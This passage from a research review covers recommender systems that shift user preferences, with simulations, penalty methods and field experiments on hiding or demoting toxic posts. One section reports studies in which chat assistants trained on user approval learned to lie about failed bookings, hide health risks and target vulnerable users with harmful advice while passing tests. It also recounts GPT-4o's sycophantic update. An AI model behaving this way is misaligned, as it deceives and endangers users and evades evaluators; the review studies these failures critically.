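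In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender sends a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, a firm left-winger, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum click rate of 75%. At the initial rate, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise this user's rate to the maximum, sending those first and then 20 left-wing posts would get about 16 clicks, one from the right-wing posts and 15 from the left-wing ones.

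The learning algorithm found this strategy without any hint. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the sequence inferring their views and much of the second quarter showing right-wing posts that they seldom clicked, then returned to posts they agreed with. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

The polarising rule was an assumption, so the simulation is not evidence that feeds polarise people. It does show that ordinary training can learn to exploit such an effect if it exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple learning method that provably reaches the best strategy, but the deep learning that platforms use might not find that strategy.

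When a recommender system is optimised for engagement, changing the user is only a means to that end, so a designer can try to prevent it. For example, the designer could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, rather than for actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a system would keep withholding political content from someone who had independently become interested in politics.

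Positive-state optimisation makes the problem more acute because its aim is to change the user. How calm people are depends on what they care about as well as what happens to them. A calm score would rise if someone anxious about an election were reassured by a good explanation of how officials count the votes, but also if three months of pottery videos left them indifferent to who wins.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

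Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict the shifts a new ranking system would cause before launching it. Their method works as follows:

1. The company collects records of the items it offered each user and the ones the user chose.
2. It trains a model to infer a user's current preferences from that history. The model learns by predicting the user's next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
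3. To test a new system, it lets the system offer items to a simulated user, draws a choice from the model, adds the choice to the history and repeats.

Under the rule in step 2, the odds of a person choosing an item rise exponentially with how engaging that person finds it. Without a rule like this, the model could predict behaviour but not the preferences behind it.

Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a bad shift. They listed a few that they were willing to trust, called them safe shifts, and penalised departures from them. One baseline is no shift at all, so that users keep the preferences they started with. The other is the shift that would occur under a random feed, which they describe as natural. The system then maximises

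value by current preferences + value by starting preferences + value by random-feed preferences

All three terms score the same chosen items. If a feed turns a cookery fan into a gambling fan, the gambling clips score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

The simulated users chose more predictably when their tastes fell within a certain region, and predictable users are easier to engage. The long-run system without a penalty moved most users into that region, and the next-step system did so to a lesser degree.

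| System | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run system without a penalty had the highest engagement, but users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by the standards they started with.

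Adding the penalty to that system cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would agree. The high total in the last row is weak evidence of success, because the system was maximising that total. Better evidence is that the preferences stayed closer to both baselines.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, the penalised system still came out ahead of the unpenalised one. But the model overestimated the total for an unpenalised long-run system (7.17 against a true figure of 3.36), while its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). It was therefore least accurate for the system that most needed checking, probably because that system pushed users into states that were rare in the past data.

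Real viewing records are also hard to interpret, because a lasting change in what people watch may come from the feed and not from their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and gives a model of how this happens. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a topic rarely shows them that topic, so it gets little information that would correct the mistake. If a campaign temporarily shows them more of it, the recommender learns from their responses and keeps showing it, so they may watch more of it after the campaign without liking it any more than before.

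### Shifts that people want

A penalty on departures from safe shifts also penalises changes that people welcome. Suppose someone tired of gambling clips asks for other videos, and two months later has lost interest in gambling. The new videos are worth little by the person's starting preferences, so the recovery counts as a loss under the penalty. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, and that nobody wants a system that keeps tastes fixed. In their simulation, the random feed also shifted people's preferences, towards the opposite region from the ranked feeds, so it is not a neutral baseline.

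Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that to establish whether a change in someone's tastes was welcome, a system needs information about that person's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Knowing what caused the change isn't enough. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, while other people enjoy a film and wish they didn't. People also care how their tastes change, and usually welcome a taste acquired through experience more than one that somebody else has engineered.

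They propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should tell that person and seek their consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also show users its current picture of their tastes and let them reject parts of it.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might change the meta-preferences and then satisfy them. The wording of a question also affects which preferences people report. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described it by its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. A platform could similarly get different answers about the same shift by asking "Would you like to feel calmer about politics?"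 or "Would you like to care less about politics?"

Asking people afterwards is easier, because they can judge a change they have lived through, but by then the change has affected their judgement. In the earlier example, YouTube's recommendations led Megan into a religion that she apparently doesn't regret joining. Most people converted by such videos would probably say they don't regret it either, whether or not they would have agreed to the change beforehand.

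*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a theoretical paper, compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. It shows that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A platform therefore has to decide which mistake is worse in each case. Caution seems right when a recommender could shape a teenager's taste in dieting videos, but it would mostly keep an adult from discovering new music.

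### When the taste is for something harmful

Harm reduction might seem to escape all this, since it can count harmful posts without asking what users want. Chee and colleagues show that it does not. In their model, as the first section explained, users come to harm only through what they find outside the recommendations:

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × harmful share of what the user would choose elsewhere

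If users' tastes are fixed, the harmful share is fixed too. The platform can then reduce harm only by getting more clicks, so a harm penalty changes nothing.

If users' tastes can change, the harmful share depends on what the platform has been showing them. Suppose a feed of brutal but permitted thrillers gets clicks 85% of the time and eventually shifts users' tastes so that half of what they choose elsewhere is harmful. Their chance of harm is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A milder feed gets clicks 80% of the time but leaves the harmful share at a fifth, so the chance of harm is 4%. The milder feed is now better whenever λ, the weight on harm, exceeds about 1.4.

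Chee and colleagues assume that each choice pulls a person's taste towards the chosen item, while an inherent taste pulls it back:

new taste = β × inherent taste + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

The stationary point is the taste at which these pulls balance, so that it stops changing on average. In the main experiment, β is 0.15, and α is 0.5 for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones. For example, someone might have an inherent taste of 0.3 on a violence scale from 0 to 1, and choose a harmful item at 1 one time in ten and recommended films the rest of the time. Their taste would settle at about 0.54 if those films are at 0.6, and at about 0.18 if they are at 0.1. In the full model the gap would widen further, because a stronger taste for violence leads to more harmful choices.

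Chee and colleagues proved that an obvious way of choosing a feed can give arbitrarily bad results. It finds the best feed for current tastes, works out where tastes would settle under that feed, and repeats. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so the weight on harm never affects the choice. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift where tastes settle, and adjusts the feed accordingly.

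They tested it on films, using real ratings to estimate people's starting tastes. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any of five categories, including violence and profanity. For each of five genres, they took 100 popular films and 100 users and calculated where each user's taste would settle. For action films, their method gave an 81.0% chance of a click and a 5.5% chance of harm, compared with 77.8% and 7.1% for a feed that ignored changes in taste. Across the genres, it cut harm by 15% to 31% relative to that feed and raised clicks. They write that their method beat every alternative on both measures in all five genres, but for fantasy films the repeated procedure got slightly more clicks (66.2% against 64.9%) with the same harm.

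The usual trade-off between clicks and harm largely disappeared because the system moved people's tastes towards films it could recommend. This is user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test. It differs from the polarising recommender only if people would prefer not to acquire a taste for severe violence, which is a question about meta-preferences. Many would, but a devoted horror fan might not, and a serious war film can earn a "Severe" rating.

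Harm reduction needs a model of how users change when permitted posts can lead people towards harmful ones. A platform that measures only each day's exposure to harmful posts could stay within its limit every day while making users want more harmful posts, which they then find on another site.

### What simulated users can establish

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives two reasons for simulating travellers who use recommenders. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to the same person without the recommendation, and withholding recommendations from many people raises ethical and commercial concerns. Neither reason is decisive, because randomly assigned groups can reveal average effects, and Facebook and Twitter have both withheld their normal ranking from large groups of users. A better reason, which Carroll and colleagues also give,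 is that nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers can compare an estimate of someone's preferences with the truth only in a simulation.

A simulation can show that an algorithm will find a strategy if users respond in a certain way, or that a remedy fails even under generous assumptions, but not how real people respond. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, users move away from opposing posts, whereas in Chee and colleagues' model, they move towards whatever they choose. A platform that based its harm reduction on the wrong model could strengthen the tastes it meant to weaken.

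### Assistants that learn to please

Developers have sometimes trained chat assistants directly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The typical failure is sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users went ahead. This second setting comes closest to user tampering, because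 the reward came from changing what the user did.

The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging drug use, violence or theft. The model learned to identify those users from their background and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average user approval would have shown only improvement, and the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

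The remedies tested worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lying, but the model began talking users out of their trips. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. The result still suggests that an assistant's stated concern for users' wellbeing is poor evidence that its advice is good for them.

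The study used simulated users, whose feedback was more extreme than most real people's. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not noticeably increase the harm, so the study does not confirm the theoretical worry that longer horizons make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this result to unstable training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

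The update had done well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' responses were positive. Their approval was presumably sincere, so collecting more of it would not have revealed the problem.

The case shows that a system can gain approval and pass a company's checks while treating users badly. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's account includes no test that removes them one by one. It also doesn't show what happened to the people who took the advice.

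In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch advice that people regret a week later, but it would also reward making people dependent on the assistant if dependent people report being satisfied. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the system that optimised for the long run without a penalty changed its users more than the one that optimised for the next step.

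Anderson and colleagues cite later studies in which people readily followed personal advice from AI without becoming any better off, and in which sycophantic models increased dependence and weakened people's intentions to help others. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a study in which sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. They also cite evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, and that people who already have some social life may benefit in the long run. A soothing assistant may therefore help some users and isolate others.

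### Training for long-run wellbeing

Several papers in 2026 argue that developers should train assistants based on what happens to people over weeks or months. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this pattern.

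Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, alongside the ordinary one. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them as a coach would, and could always overrule it. Choosing a coach gives users a way to say how they want to change, which Ashton and Franklin thought recommenders lacked. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also consider the objection that a menu of roles would be enough without any change in training. They reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against the role, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

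Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, draw a warning from the history of recommenders. Companies moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but they mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back. Retention can rise with compulsive use, so even over a longer period it did not measure users' welfare. Denton and colleagues also complain that current training steers assistants away from bad behaviour more than towards good long-term outcomes for users. In the terms used for feeds, this training is closer to harm reduction than to positive-state optimisation.

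But their own evidence shows how a positive target could go wrong. They cite research in which AI made workers feel more capable, and other research in which relying on it gave people a false sense of competence. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Training an assistant to raise confidence could reward all of these outcomes.

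Kanwal and Tran go further and propose governing how people's preferences develop. They would let an AI system influence people only in ways that leave those people's values coherent, that rest on accurate beliefs and that the people themselves would endorse on reflection. These conditions rule out the pottery videos that make someone stop caring about an election. But a company able to check these conditions would have a detailed model of how to change its users' values, which it could use for other purposes.

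None of the three papers reports training an assistant in the way it recommends. The easiest proposal to adopt is probably Anderson and colleagues' suggestion that developers rerun the same conversations after every major update to see whether the assistant has become more agreeable. OpenAI's launch process had no such check in April 2025. After the withdrawal, the company said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

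## Field experiments that hide or demote harmful content

Researchers have hidden or demoted harmful posts for randomly chosen users and compared those users with others whose feeds were unchanged. In some experiments, exposure to harmful posts fell by more than 90%. Users with altered feeds felt less angry while scrolling and slightly warmer towards political opponents. But in the experiment that tracked symptoms of anxiety and depression, those symptoms got worse.

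### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

The first very large experiment of this kind sorted posts by emotion rather than harm. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Some users saw fewer posts containing a positive word, and others saw fewer containing a negative one. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. The posts stayed visible on the pages of the friends who wrote them.

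Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds omitted posts at random. Separate controls were needed because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so withholding a tenth of positive posts shortens a feed about twice as much as withholding a tenth of negative ones.

Kramer and colleagues then counted emotional words in what users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and slightly more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 SD, far below what researchers usually call small. Kramer and colleagues argued that on a site of Facebook's size, even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

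The change in what people wrote may not reflect a change in mood, though. The software looked for single words, so it could count "not a good day" as positive. Kross and colleagues later found that emotional words in Facebook posts don't track how people say they feel, which weakens the result further. The experiment also made people write less. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

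The dispute over consent attracted more attention than the experiment's effect. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided the experiment fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. He defended the decision to publish, but wrote that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent with" informed consent and the chance to opt out.

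Researchers can avoid the problem by observing users without changing their feeds. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and tried to estimate contagion statistically. But friends often react to the same events, and observation alone can't fully separate that from contagion. More recent experimenters have instead recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that changes the feed after the platform has sent it. The experimenters don't need the platform's permission, and participants know they are in a study, although they usually can't be told what will change without biasing the result.

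### Hiding toxic posts and engagement

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter. They defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might make someone leave a discussion. A classifier estimated what share of readers would call each post or comment toxic. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for six weeks, it hid everything with an estimated share above 30% from a randomly chosen group. It hid 7% of what these users would have seen, and the average toxicity of their feeds was 73% lower than in the control group.

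*Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) reports that hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. Users also saw 27% fewer adverts there. The effects on overall engagement were smaller on Twitter and smallest on YouTube. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. A company that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't can therefore expect to lose some attention to them, which gives it a reason to leave the posts up.

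Someone may hate a vicious argument and still be unable to stop reading it, so people who use a product less after a change don't necessarily like it less, as an economist might normally conclude. To separate use from enjoyment, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, even though clicking earned them nothing. Participants also stated how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a later task, an amount that should be higher if they find the posts unpleasant.

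According to the dissertation's abstract, the combined evidence shows that toxicity can raise engagement and lower welfare, but the survey supports only part of that. People seemed to ask for more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They asked for about the same amount to read a post with swearing as a milder version, and found the one with swearing more entertaining. Scoring both kinds of post on one toxicity scale treats them as the same problem.

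### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Some of the same researchers then tested whether hiding toxic posts makes people feel better (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, and scored posts and comments with Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It hid those that scored above 0.33, meaning Perspective predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. Posts below a hidden one moved up to fill the gap.

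The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One treatment group also lost posts that a second Jigsaw model scored as "alienating", meaning they treat people as inferior or as outsiders. One control group lost posts at random, as in the Facebook experiment, to test whether any worsening came from losing toxic posts or from losing any posts.

| Group | Share of participants | Content hidden | Toxic share of what they still saw |
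|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 20% | 0% | 7.63% |
| Random posts hidden | 20% | 6.0% | 7.86% |
| Toxic posts hidden | 30% | 7.6% | 0.07% |
| Toxic or alienating posts hidden | 30% | 9.0% | 0.03% |

The main analysis compares the first two groups with the last two. It covers 664 people who used the extension and answered the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 questionnaires at the start and after six weeks. One wave took part during the 2024 US election campaign and another in the summer of 2025.

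Hiding toxic posts raised an index of depression and anxiety symptoms by 0.15 SD. On the original scales, that was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 0.9 out of 24 for depression. The share of people above a cutoff for moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points, from about 31%. For this figure, the researchers multiplied the depression score by 9/8 to match the longer version of the questionnaire, which in practice lowers the cutoff from 10 to 9. With the usual cutoff of 10, the rise is 9.3 percentage points.

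Hiding random posts did not cause similar harm. Symptoms in that group were 0.08 SD lower than in the group that lost nothing, a difference well within chance. Compared with hiding random posts, hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.20 SD. The random group lost somewhat fewer posts, so the comparison is imperfect, but ordinary disruption to the feed is unlikely to explain the harm. Participants who lost toxic posts were also no more likely than the others to report that their experience of social media had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of a filter.

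An effect of 0.15 SD is large for such a small change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare it with a trial of a meditation app, which improved a similar index by 0.46 SD in four weeks, and with a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but if the figures are right, hiding one post in twelve on a desktop computer harmed users more than leaving Facebook helped them.

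### Why a cleaner feed might feel lonelier

The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts often come from people the user knows or cares about. Suppose a friend writes a long, foul-mouthed post about a landlord. A classifier may score it as toxic, but the user learns what is happening to the friend by reading it. If the post is hidden, the user loses a reason to get in touch. Ranking by calm buried a friend's news of illness in the first section's example, and a toxicity filter could similarly bury a friend's anger.

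Several results fit this account. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, while anger and fear of missing out hardly changed. Symptoms rose by 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often know little about each other. In the Facebook and X groups, the increase was larger for users whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts.

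Political attachment seemed to matter too. Symptoms rose by 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 SD among Republicans, compared with 0.03 SD among independents. Hidden political posts that clearly favoured one party usually favoured the user's own. One possible explanation is that partisans felt more alone in their cause when they no longer saw allies fighting for it.

The evidence for loneliness is weaker than the headline figure of 0.34 SD suggests. The researchers added the loneliness questions after the first wave showed symptoms getting worse, to look for an explanation, and they mistakenly left out one of the three standard questions. The headline figure comes from 342 answers, two each from 171 people in the second wave. First-wave participants answered the questions only at a twelve-week follow-up, where the difference was 0.07 SD, which could easily be chance. Combining the waves gives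 0.21 SD.

The platform differences don't fit perfectly either. Ordinary personal accounts supplied about 20% of posts on Facebook and 10% on X, yet the estimated effect was at least as large among X users. The researchers guessed which accounts belonged to peers from signs such as few likes and no verification badge, so some "friends" were probably strangers. Politics can explain only part of the effect on Facebook, where about 9% of toxic posts were political. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds or stronger party loyalties, so those users may differ in other relevant ways.

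A second explanation is that rude strangers make people feel good about themselves by comparison. Participants shown fewer toxic posts did rate themselves less favourably relative to others, by 0.19 SD. But this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers give it little weight.

### How much the mental-health result can bear

The best reason to take the result seriously is that the second wave, which ran outside any election campaign, showed about the same effect on symptoms as the first. The preregistered analysis also gives a similar estimate, between 0.12 and 0.14 SD depending on which participants it includes.

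The sample is small, however. The researchers planned to enrol about 2,578 people but could afford only 1,394, and half of those did not complete the six-week survey. Dropout was almost identical in the treatment and control groups, which makes serious bias less likely, but the margin of error still runs from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. With this precision, the study can detect an effect only if it estimates it at 0.10 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the researchers could have detected it only by overestimating it at least twofold. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

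The pattern across users also raises a doubt about this result. If losing toxic posts makes people worse off, users whose feeds were more toxic to begin with should have been hurt more, but they showed no larger effect. Perhaps the effect depends on whose posts disappear, as the researchers believe, and how many are removed matters little.

Participants in the study were 41 years old on average and did most of their social media browsing on a desktop, and the extension did not filter content on their phones. The results may not apply to teenagers, whose exposure worries many critics most. The threshold for toxicity was also low. Perspective labelled nearly 8% of viewed content toxic, whereas Facebook's published prevalence for bullying was 0.08% of views. The second treatment group provides little check on the classifier, since it lost mostly the same posts as the first. The experiment therefore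 tested the removal of ordinary rudeness along with any serious abuse. It gives little reason to relax a firm limit on content that encourages self-harm, which made up at most a tiny part of what the filter removed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms keep moderating but cover toxic posts with a warning that users can click past, let users set their own thresholds, and treat posts by peers more leniently than posts by public figures and institutions. They tested none of these changes. A warning still lets users read a friend's post, but the earlier survey experiment suggests that toxicity makes people curious, so many users might click on the posts it covers. Leniency towards peers has a more serious drawback. Bullies are often peers, so a rule that spares a friend's rant about a landlord might also spare a classmate's insults.

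### Demoting partisan hostility on X

An experiment that used a narrower definition of harm had a more encouraging result. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied posts that express contempt for the other party or for democratic norms. During the US presidential campaign in the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds contained some political posts. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, as about one post in ten did before the experiment began.

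The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, whose exposure to them fell by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. Participants answered short surveys inside the feed and a longer one the day after the study. The table gives the differences from the control groups on scales from 0 to 100.

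| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, in the feed | No significant change | No significant change |

Piccardi and colleagues, who published their study in *Science* in 2025, note that Americans' feelings towards the other party have typically taken about three years to change by two points out of a hundred, the change measured after the study. The comparison with three years makes the effect sound larger, though both descriptions are correct. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary from the journal's publisher, adds that nobody knows whether the change lasts.

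The changes in anger and sadness did not last until the follow-up survey, which covered emotions on social media over the past week and showed no significant difference. This may be because the extension placed each in-feed survey just after the position of a hostile post. In the first experiment, the control group had often just read that post, while the treatment group had not. The five-point difference in anger is therefore a fair estimate of the effect moments after such a post, but probably too high for a whole evening on X.

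In this experiment, users who saw fewer hostile posts became less angry and less sad but did not report feeling calmer. This matters for the choice between the two objectives because removing what makes people angry may not produce the calm that positive-state optimisation would aim for.

The findings of the mental-health study and this one are compatible. The mental-health study hid all kinds of rudeness for six weeks and measured self-reported symptoms over the previous two weeks, while this one demoted a specific kind of political hostility for one week and measured neither loneliness nor symptoms. Someone could be less angry while scrolling in the first week and lonelier by the sixth. Partisan contempt may also be worse for viewers than a friend's swearing, in which case a narrow definition of harm would serve them better than a broad one.

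Demotion itself is unlikely to explain the difference. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship kept the team from removing any posts. Users could still find the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough, but exposure fell by 91%, so for most viewers demotion had much the same effect as hiding. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a separate set of field experiments, also included a ranking that demoted toxic posts.

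Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. This is slightly at odds with the earlier finding that hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about a tenth, but that effect was smaller on Twitter, and a week may be too short to detect it. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, so demoting them may reduce engagement less than hiding everything rude.

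### Benefits to people other than the viewer

The experiments are better evidence that hiding abuse helps other people than that it helps the viewer. In the engagement study, the average toxicity of the posts and comments written by users who saw fewer toxic posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written. Everyone who read those users' posts therefore had a slightly more civil feed, even without the extension. Warmer feelings towards the other party may likewise help that party's members more than the person who has them.

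None of these experiments could measure the effect on targets of abuse, because an extension changes only one person's screen. If it hides an insulting reply, the person insulted and all their friends can still read it. A platform that demoted the reply for everyone could spare the target some humiliation and reduce the poster's audience. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline. They estimate that worse symptoms cost about $158 per participant over six weeks, but stress that this figure leaves out all such benefits and can't be weighed against them.

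Applying a filter to everyone might also change its downside for viewers. In the experiment, participants couldn't see arguments that their friends could still see and discuss, which may have made them feel left out. If nobody saw those arguments, there would be less to miss. But a friend whose angry posts reached nobody might feel lonelier too. Randomly assigning whole groups of friends, rather than individuals, could test both possibilities, but that is hard to do with a browser extension.

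In most proposals, the harm penalty counts only harm to the person who sees the post. For ordinary rudeness, the best available evidence suggests that this harm may be small or even negative, so a platform that set its penalty this way might have no reason to demote an insult aimed at someone else. To justify demoting it, the penalty would also have to count harm to the person insulted. A classifier for this would detect attacks on people instead of bad language, and would not flag the rant about the landlord unless the landlord was likely to read it.

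## Field experiments that promote valued content

A platform can move better posts up the feed or add new ones instead of hiding bad ones. The largest experiment with this approach slightly reduced hostility between political parties, but wellbeing did not change and users reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Other researchers have ranked posts by what users say they want, or by values that users choose, and tested the results in a single sitting. Meditation and music apps come closest to positive-state optimisation because many people open them to feel calmer, but there is very little evidence that their recommendations work.

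### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 US adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The experiment ran for about six months from September 2024, through a presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the text of the first posts in their feeds, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server could reorder the posts, remove some or add others before the page appeared. It returned the control group's feeds unchanged after the same delay, so that slower pages couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

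Three of the five rankers came from a competition judged by a panel of academics. The team chose the other two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped fund the experiment. Roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people received each ranker, and about 2,700 were in the control group. A "bridging" post is likely to help people who disagree understand each other.

| Ranker | What it promoted | What happened to other posts |
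|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments showing reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity | They moved down |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same | They moved down, especially insults, threats, fearmongering and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democratic politician | The most political fifth of the feed disappeared |
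| Diverse Approval | Political and social posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find worthwhile | All other posts on such issues disappeared |
| Add News | Stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's usual topics | They stayed, with news making up at most 15% of the feed |

These rankers promote posts with good qualities rather than predicting how a reader will feel. The experiment therefore shows whether such posts improve people's state of mind, but not what a system would achieve by aiming at it directly.

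Good qualities in content are also hard to measure. The team dropped a classifier for nuance because it had mostly learned to detect long comments, so the ranker would have promoted those. They also decided not to demote profanity, because the profanity classifier flagged too many constructive posts. For Diverse Approval, they did not systematically check the language model's predictions of Republicans' and Democrats' opinions against those of real people in each party.

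### Less hostility but no gain in wellbeing

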